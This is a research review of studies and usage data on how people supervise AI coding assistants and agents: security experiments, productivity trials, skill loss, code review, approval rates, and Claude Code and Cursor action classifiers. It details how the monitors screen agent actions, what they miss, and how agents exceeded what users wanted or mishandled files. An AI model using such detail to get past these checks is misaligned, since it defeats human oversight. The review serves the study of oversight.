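People with the assistant did worse on the first four tasks, but the percentages represent very few people. For message signing, 21% is three people out of 14, and 3% is one out of 33. The clearest gaps were in particular mistakes. On the database task, 36% of those with the assistant left their code open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form field, compared with 7% of those without it. If the assistant had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.041), just under the usual 5% limit.

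When Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience and security training, the p-value for the effect across all tasks was 0.056, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. No single task met the stricter threshold they used to account for testing several tasks. Their abstract describes the code written with the assistant as "significantly less secure", which is a little stronger than the adjusted analysis supports.

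The results on confidence matter more for supervision. On every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assistant group, people who gave insecure answers trusted the assistant more. On the task about the permitted folder, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those who gave secure answers. Most of the secure answers differed a good deal from anything the assistant had produced. Knowing about security may explain both the distrust and the editing, so the data don't show that distrust alone would have helped.

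Participants checked their work, but often only for whether the code ran correctly, not whether it was secure. One participant received signing code that lacked a line needed to load a library. The participant used the error messages to work out what was missing, wrote tests that passed, and submitted an answer that was correct but insecure. Another said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

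Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, ran a similar comparison with 44 professional developers. Each did one of two tasks with Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other without it. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to let a program read the number of unread messages in a Gmail account with the owner's consent. The researchers told all the developers in advance that they would grade the security of their code.

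On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without. But none of the answers was fully secure in either group, and individual security faults occurred about equally often with and without Copilot. Developers rarely recognized the problem. They explicitly rated 3 of the 44 answers written with Copilot as insecure, and 8 of the 44 written without it. That difference was not statistically significant.

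Mousavi and colleagues then reopened 38 of the saved Copilot sessions and asked Copilot to review the code against good security practice. It fixed 13 of the 14 outdated or unspecified encryption versions and 42% of the cases in which the code failed to check that it had reached the right server. Several faults in the Gmail task remained, and Copilot didn't mention them. Copilot could still have corrected many faults if asked, but only two of the 44 developers had deliberately raised security in their prompts. The others knew that security mattered, but five only repeated the task's own wording about a secure connection and the rest left it out of their prompts. Part of the failure was therefore in how developers specified the task, before they checked any code.

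### Experienced developers on their own projects

Freelancers and students working on an unfamiliar task may check code less carefully than people who will have to maintain it. METR, a research organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, therefore ran a trial with developers on projects they already knew, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

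Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards still believed it had. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they forecast 76 minutes with it and later estimated 80, but the measured slowdown corresponds to 119 minutes.

This gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them. Programmers can also underestimate the benefit, as participants in Peng's experiment did when they guessed that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured effect.

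The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* attributes the slowdown to time spent finding and fixing errors, steering the AI and waiting for it. If that is right, these developers kept a good deal of control, which took extra time, since the first two activities are verification and intervention. But the overall time doesn't show how many faults their checks caught. Their misjudgment about speed also doesn't show that they misjudged the code, because a person can be wrong about how long a task took and still review the code carefully.

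### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Its February 2026 update covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much AI's benefit had grown since early 2025.

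The experiment required developers to do about half their tasks without AI, and more developers than before declined to take part on those terms. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, for a total of 26 hours out of 100. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%. Those eight tasks are still randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, but the result no longer describes the developer's whole job.

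METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the real speedup. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. METR did collect data, but the people and tasks were not representative, so The Next Web's article goes too far in reporting that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to take part.

Agents also made time hard to measure, because some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy. An hour of recorded time might include ten minutes of attention to the agent's task. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote. If people write more tests when they use an agent, they spend part of the time saved on verification, and a comparison of completion times would not show that saving.

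The missing participants may be the most important ones for studying control. METR says it probably has too little data on the most active users of AI, who presumably also hand over the most work. Paying more or running shorter, more intense experiments might bring some of them back. METR is also considering assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop developers from choosing their tasks to suit the experiment, but would probably discourage even more of the active users from joining.

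### Learning a library with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) also had trouble keeping participants from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

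Shen and Tamkin, both at Anthropic, studied whether people who learn with AI acquire the skills they would need to supervise it. They recruited 52 people who had programmed in Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each participant had up to 35 minutes to work on two small Trio tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could produce complete, correct answers to both tasks. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, work out what code did and answer questions about concepts.

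Participants who used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 points is about 15%. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The gap was largest in debugging, the skill most obviously useful for checking an agent's work, and smallest in reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without the assistant ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. The researchers hadn't planned to compare results by type of question, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result. But it fits Bainbridge's worry that people who supervise machines lose the practice that made them competent.

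How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| What the participant did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then gradually handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the assistant debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
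| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The lowest scores came from people who had the assistant check their code, below even those who had it write all of the code. The highest scores came from two people who also let it write the code but then questioned it until they understood the answer. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the table can't show that asking more questions would have raised anyone's score. Curious people may ask more questions and also learn more anyway.

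The quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment didn't measure what people would remember a month later or whether they would catch up with further use. Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant, but they expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which require less thought about what to ask.

### Do people catch the faults in AI-written code?

Researchers could measure how well people review an agent's work by planting known faults in its pull requests and counting how many the reviewers find. No published experiment appears to have done this by late 2026, so there is no detection rate to report. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) lists controlled studies of reviewers' fatigue and automation bias (the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily) among the research still to be done.

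The closest experiment is by Singh and colleagues, whose results Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Singh and colleagues had 385 developers decide whether to accept a proposed revision to a piece of code. The revision was either correct or incorrect, and a label attributed it to a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect on the developers' decisions, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Rahman and colleagues don't give the rates.

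If this also holds for agents' pull requests, keeping them small and simple may protect a team more than labelling them as AI-written. But the developers in the experiment judged single revisions, while an agent's change may span many files. For example, a refund rule in one file may be faulty because of shipping dates in another.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, planted faults too, but deliberately didn't count who found them. They tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code before Copilot and ChatGPT were generally available. The researchers labeled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool and varied which participants saw the labels.

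Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex passages. Their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length as before, which the researchers take to mean that participants read it no more thoroughly. Looking longer might help people find faults, but there is no count of faults found to show whether it did. Fourteen of the 32 participants consulted the prompt shown with the labelled code, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. This may be the more useful result, because a reviewer who has the prompt can notice when the code doesn't match it, though a prompt as vague as the shop owner's wouldn't help them spot the wrong refund.

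Other experiments on labels give mixed results. According to Rahman and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found in a laboratory study of 28 students that telling participants a model had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance. This differs from Singh's result, but Tang's participants had to repair the code, while Singh's only had to accept or reject it.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,636 sessions in which 917 students on an introductory course prompted a model to write short C programs. Whenever the model's code was correct, the system tried to replace it with a version containing a small fault. Students then saw which test had failed and could edit the code or change their prompt.

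Beginners tended to choose a remedy that suited the fault, whether it was in the code or in their prompt. After a planted fault in the code, they more often edited the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. After a failure caused by their own prompt, they more often rewrote the prompt, for instance by adding a missing case. But they already knew from the failed test that something was wrong, and they had been warned in the course to expect mistakes.

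Giving reviewers a second model's comments may not help them much with the most serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. With these reviews, the experts found a larger number of minor problems but not of severe ones. The reviews also saved no time and made the experts no more confident. They seem to have drawn the experts' attention to whatever the model flagged, which helps with severe problems only if the model flags them.

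### Short tasks, older tools and several agents

Most of these experiments fit into an afternoon. Shen and Tamkin allowed 35 minutes for the programming, and Khojah and colleagues allowed ten minutes per file. That is too short for participants to get bored with approving an agent's work, or to discover six months later that nobody understands the code. METR's trials are closer to ordinary work because the developers chose real tasks from their own projects, but they measured time and didn't count the faults that developers missed.

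The tools are usually out of date before the results appear. Mousavi's and Shen's experiments, both published in 2026, used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and neither gave participants an agent that could work through a whole task on its own. Results about speed probably go out of date fastest, as METR's second trial suggests. Results about people, such as their overconfidence in code that passes their own tests, may last longer. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones won't necessarily be easier to catch, since a reviewer who almost never finds a fault has less reason to keep looking.

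Almost all the experiments gave each person a single assistant. *ParallelPilot* (2026), an exception, built a dashboard for running several coding sessions at once and tested it with 16 developers in 80-minute sessions. The study can help show which tools make supervision easier, but it did not measure how many planted faults a supervisor misses.

Before building the dashboard, they had interviewed 14 developers who already worked this way, all of whom found coordinating and monitoring the sessions a burden. The developers most reliably missed errors and agents' requests for clarification, so an agent's question about the half-shipped order might sit unanswered in a window nobody was looking at. In these sessions, each agent could at least ask the developer directly. Experiments have yet to test how well a person can supervise agents through a lead agent's summary, which may omit the question.

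## Usage records from coding tools: approvals, interruptions and questions

Companies that offer coding agents record how people use them. These records cover months of ordinary work with current models, which the experiments could not. But users chose how to work, so new and experienced users may behave differently for reasons other than experience.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) combines records from Claude Code with records from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to connect their software to Claude. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. They couldn't reliably tell which API requests belonged to the same job, so they took a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from the API, nearly half of them in software engineering. Long jobs count for more in this sample because they contain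 more tool calls.

The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Other measurements, such as how complex a task was or why a user had interrupted, required reading the records and making a judgment. The researchers couldn't read the records themselves for privacy reasons, so they had Claude do it.

Anthropic checked Claude's classifications against internal data where it could. When Claude found no human involvement in a tool call, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Many records contain text from a person who isn't steering the agent, such as a message that the agent is moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

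### Turn lengths

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast and people were returning to work after the holidays. In *SWE-chat*, whose records run to September 2026, the same percentile was almost an hour.

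A long turn shows that nobody stopped the agent or sent it a new request, but the person may have been watching closely or away from the computer. A faster model, or several subagents working at once, can also do the same work in a shorter turn without giving the person any more control.

The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the only cause, and that people also came to trust the tool, gave it harder tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. It also thinks models can handle more autonomy than people give them. For comparison, it cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. That success rate seems a good reason to check on the model sooner.

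Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined what happens within a turn, using Claude to classify about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work.

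By that definition, the rule for a half-shipped order is a planning decision, so people usually seem to keep control of the kind of choice that matters most to the shop. However, the classifier can only count decisions it detects in the record, so it might miss a refund rule that the agent wrote without mentioning it and the user never noticed.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

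Anthropic explains both trends as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. A new user who approves every action can reject a bad one before it runs, and so has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, people kept roughly as much control as before.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. In another 13%, it stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Users who turn off permission prompts still get these questions, because no permission mode answers them on the user's behalf, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

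The count of questions doesn't measure how often Claude should have asked but didn't. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. In *SWE-chat*, agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. The two studies may have counted questions differently, and *SWE-chat* covers a small group of open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions, so it isn't clear which study's findings are more typical.

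Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models presumably needed less correcting. But Claude classified tasks as successful or not from the records, so a task with a fault that nobody noticed during the session could easily count as a success.

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. People were therefore less involved in the work that probably required the most decisions. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users.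 Some customers may also check the work later in their own systems, which Anthropic can't see.

### Do experienced users watch more or look less?

The same figures could also mean that experienced users have grown used to the agent and look at its work less. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarized the study as showing that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

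Anthropic's interpretation holds only if people watch the sessions they auto-approve, but the published interruption rate combines all sessions. Suppose an experienced user auto-approves 40 out of 100 sessions and ignores them. If this person interrupts 15% of turns in the other 60, and all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rate is still 9%.

Experienced users may also have longer turns, which give them more opportunities to interrupt. In Anthropic's later study, a prompt led to about five actions in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one. If new and experienced users of Claude Code had turns of these lengths, experienced users would interrupt less often per action (0.75 times per 100 actions, compared with 1 for new users), even though they interrupt a larger share of turns (9%, compared with 5%). The later study rated people's expertise in the task, not their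 experience with Claude Code, so this calculation shows only that the rate per turn can be misleading.

Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. People most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step alone.

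The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. They may have preferred auto-approve from the beginning. Until August 2026, Claude Code also required people to approve actions unless they changed a setting, which some new users may not have found yet.

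Other records show that people do pay attention, though mostly after the agent has finished a turn. Users in *SWE-chat* interrupted 4.5% of turns and responded to another 45.7% with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. An interruption rate therefore misses most of their visible corrections. *SWE-chat* classes a session as vibe coding if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, whether or not anybody read it. Even in these sessions, the most common type of user kept a stable goal and corrected the agent meticulously.

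These corrections cover only what users noticed, and users can't read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites a company estimate that Anthropic's engineers and researchers would each need 424 hours to read one week's output from their agents, far more than the 168 hours in a week. People who do look may defer to the agent. In a randomized trial reported in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026), professional analysts went along with the agent's randomly assigned preference 86% of the time.

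Anthropic could test its explanation with existing records by following the same users over time and counting interruptions per action in only the sessions they auto-approved. A falling rate would suggest they were looking less, unless the agent was also making fewer mistakes. To account for that, researchers would need to identify harmful or unwanted actions independently and measure what share of them users stopped. Researchers could also run an experiment that places a harmless but alarming action in the middle of a long auto-approved turn. Experienced users should catch such actions at least as often as new users if people move from approving to monitoring, but less often if they look less with experience, even if they interrupt more often overall.

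So far, the records indicate that experienced users stopped approving many individual actions but still intervened. They don't show whether users intervened when it mattered.

### What a 93% approval rate can and cannot show

New users may not have been very careful either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that people approve without thinking but doesn't prove it, because most of the actions were probably fine.

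A person who approves 93% of an agent's proposed actions may be stopping almost none of the harmful ones or all of them. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a person refuses 70. If the refusals are random, they stop 0.7 harmful actions on average, and about nine get through. If the person is discerning, the refusals include all 10 harmful actions and 60 that were harmless but unnecessary.

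In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an approval rate of 97%. This figure and the earlier one may cover different users or kinds of prompt, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful. A person who approves 97% of actions still refuses 30 in every 1,000, which would be enough to block all the harmful ones if there were ten. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they evidently don't accept everything it shows them, though a plan is easier to disagree with than a single command.

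Approval prompts are often hard to judge, even for someone who reads them, because they usually show the command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that an uninformative prompt contributed to 31 of them and auto-approval to 80.

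### A test with planted commands

To test whether people can tell harmful actions from safe ones, researchers have to know which actions are harmful. In an experiment Anthropic described in August, a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

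Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. At that rate, between eight and nine of the ten harmful actions in the earlier example would get through, only slightly better than if testers had refused at random. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a deleted file, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, which would show how well they could tell harmful commands from harmless ones. Still, anyone paying attention should have questioned these commands, and a drop from 17% to 5% is what you'd expect if people get tired of prompts.

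Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both together would have raised the total only slightly, to 943, or 89.6%.

Many users were already avoiding permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active terminal users had created a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions, so for those users the realistic alternative to automatic screening was no screening.

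### How auto mode screens actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the mode immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because people can review and undo those through version control. A second model, called a classifier, checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

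The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring toward blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands the decision to a person.

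Subagents need an extra check because the lead agent's instructions look to the classifier like the user's, so any task appears authorized. The classifier therefore checks each assignment when the lead agent delegates it, while it can still compare the assignment with the user's request. It also reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back to the lead agent.

Anthropic has published several error rates:

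| What the classifier screened | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions (March) | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% by mistake |
| Real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted (March) | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send private data elsewhere (March) | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers (August) | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
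| Invented attacks by the safety company Apollo Research (August) | Not given | Missed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

The 17% figure comes closest to ordinary use, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Like the agent, the classifier has to interpret vague requests, and it can make the same mistake.

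At the March error rates, auto mode would block about eight of the ten harmful actions in the earlier example and about four of the 990 harmless ones. Harmful actions are probably much rarer in practice. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, auto mode would block about 40 harmless actions in every 10,000 and at most one harmful one. A person asked to review every block would soon start ignoring them, so it makes sense for the agent to try another approach before asking.

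Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose the mode themselves, and the manual sessions may have involved riskier work because Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive tasks, where mistakes do more damage.

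The results on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file, also need careful interpretation. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But even with permissions bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its newest models, so most of the protection seems to come from the models themselves. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could detect a malicious software package whose instructions look like a normal step in running the tests.

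Auto mode became the default on most of Anthropic's plans in August. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The new default makes Anthropic's February measure less useful, because a session without permission prompts may now only mean that the user did not change the settings.

### Cursor's Auto-review

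*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar system in the code editor Cursor. Allowlists and sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, cover many commands. A small classifier reviews the remaining actions that need judgment. It can open files before deciding, so it can read a script that a permission prompt would show a person only by name.

Auto-review blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. As in Claude Code, the agent first gets an explanation and a chance to find a safer way. Only about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. Some of Cursor's corporate customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

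These figures show that Auto-review rarely interrupts people, which was one of its aims, but they don't measure how many harmful actions it misses, since a classifier that approved everything would interrupt people even less. Cursor tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from its developers' sessions and on invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak give no error rates. OpenAI has also built a reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions using it stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

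### Should people have to approve every action?

Anthropic argued in February that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It considers it more important that people can monitor an agent and intervene. The August experiment supports the first part of this argument. Willison, who has often warned about the security of coding agents, agrees that constantly asking people to click "OK" won't make them behave safely.

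Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer approvals, since it sells agents that do more work when they stop less often. In March, however, it conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. One engineer Vorwerck interviewed turns off auto mode for such work and checks each command himself, because he remains responsible for what happens.

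Asking people to approve fewer actions might make them more attentive. On the public API, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Intervening afterwards is little use for those. If a tool asked for approval only before irreversible actions, a person would see about one prompt per 125 calls. But the tool would have to recognize these actions in advance, and would sometimes make mistakes.

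Better approval prompts could also help, although adding more information doesn't always. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing what agents showed them because of time pressure, fatigue or the amount of material. The paper recommends, among other things, that prompts show whether the person could undo the action.

Sometimes a command doesn't contain the information a person needs to decide whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this as a new difficulty, in addition to the old one that people seldom read permission screens. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code still often approved some kinds of action without a close look.

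Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. That would limit the damage even when both the person and the classifier miss something. For example, an agent working on the cancel button can't issue refunds by mistake if it has no access to the shop's live payment system.

But the agent can still write the wrong refund rule, and in auto mode the classifier doesn't check that edit because the file is inside the project. The owner has a better chance of catching the mistake in a plan, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people do challenge the plans an agent shows them.

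## What AI laboratories report about their own work

The companies that build coding agents are also among their heaviest users. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of people using OpenAI's Codex managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. More than two thirds of OpenAI's own researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If other programmers start working the same way, the laboratories' figures are an early indication of how much supervision will remain. But the laboratories sell these tools and decide what to measure.

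### Agents now run for more hours than researchers work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that, by mid-August 2026, the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Until June, there had been fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. By November, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published that month. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

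At that rate, agents run for about 46 hours per researcher per day. A researcher who spent the whole workday watching them would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. That may be plenty for an agent that occasionally checks a training run, but it is very little for one rewriting the training code.

Running time is a poor measure of what the agents achieved. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warns against reading the figure as a threefold increase in productivity. An agent that works for six hours without making progress adds more to the total than one that fixes a bug in ten minutes.

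Spending figures have the same weakness. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. This use doubled twice in about two months, which fits the pace in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

The count of simultaneous agents is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI includes subagents in it. A researcher with a peak of four may be following four separate jobs, or may have started one lead agent that started three helpers. The researcher can question each agent directly in the first case, but may have only one summary to read in the second.

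### How often people step in

According to OpenAI's September report, agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but the agents still needed "significant human steering", especially on harder tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

The November report gave the share of tasks that agents completed without any human help:

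| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents may have finished some of the other 54% of the shorter tasks in October with a researcher's help. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents finish 46 alone, finish another 30 after a researcher corrects them, and fail at 24. The success rate would then be 46% for a researcher who leaves an agent running overnight and 76% for one who stays to correct it. The 30 is invented, but some tasks must fall into that group, given how many of the earlier successes involved an intervention.

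In the September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. A month later, its agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. The two claims are compatible because the definition allows for human direction, so an agent can qualify however often someone has to correct it.

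Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated that coding agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the remaining 75% of serving-code tasks as failures. If the rates count only unaided work, as EconoTimes suggests, calling them all failures is too harsh, because some may have succeeded with human help.

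A researcher can't safely assume that agents who do well on one kind of task will do well on another. Someone who stopped checking agents because they were so good at monitoring would find them much less reliable on the serving code. The overall rate of 46% is not a good estimate for either kind of work.

### What people keep for themselves

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. It measured the output in tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces. Output in every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. OpenAI says people still choose what to research, which results to follow up, and when to scale up, pause or release a system.

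That may well be true, but the token count is weak evidence for it. "Refund only the items that haven't shipped" is seven words, and the code that implements it might be 300 lines. So even if agents did all the planning, it would make up a small share of their output. The 300 lines may also contain decisions, which would be counted as building.

Researchers interviewed in OpenAI's November report criticized the agents' judgment about research and complained of "AI slop", a common term for careless machine-made work. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the model GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. So by the autumn, agents had begun to do at least some of the thinking that people had reserved for themselves.

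Anthropic asked its own staff similar questions a year earlier. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it.

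Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people to estimate how much they "could currently fully delegate". Their answers indicate what they thought Claude could be trusted with, not how much they actually handed over. Anthropic also acknowledges that some respondents may have counted only tasks that need no checking, while others included tasks that need a light check.

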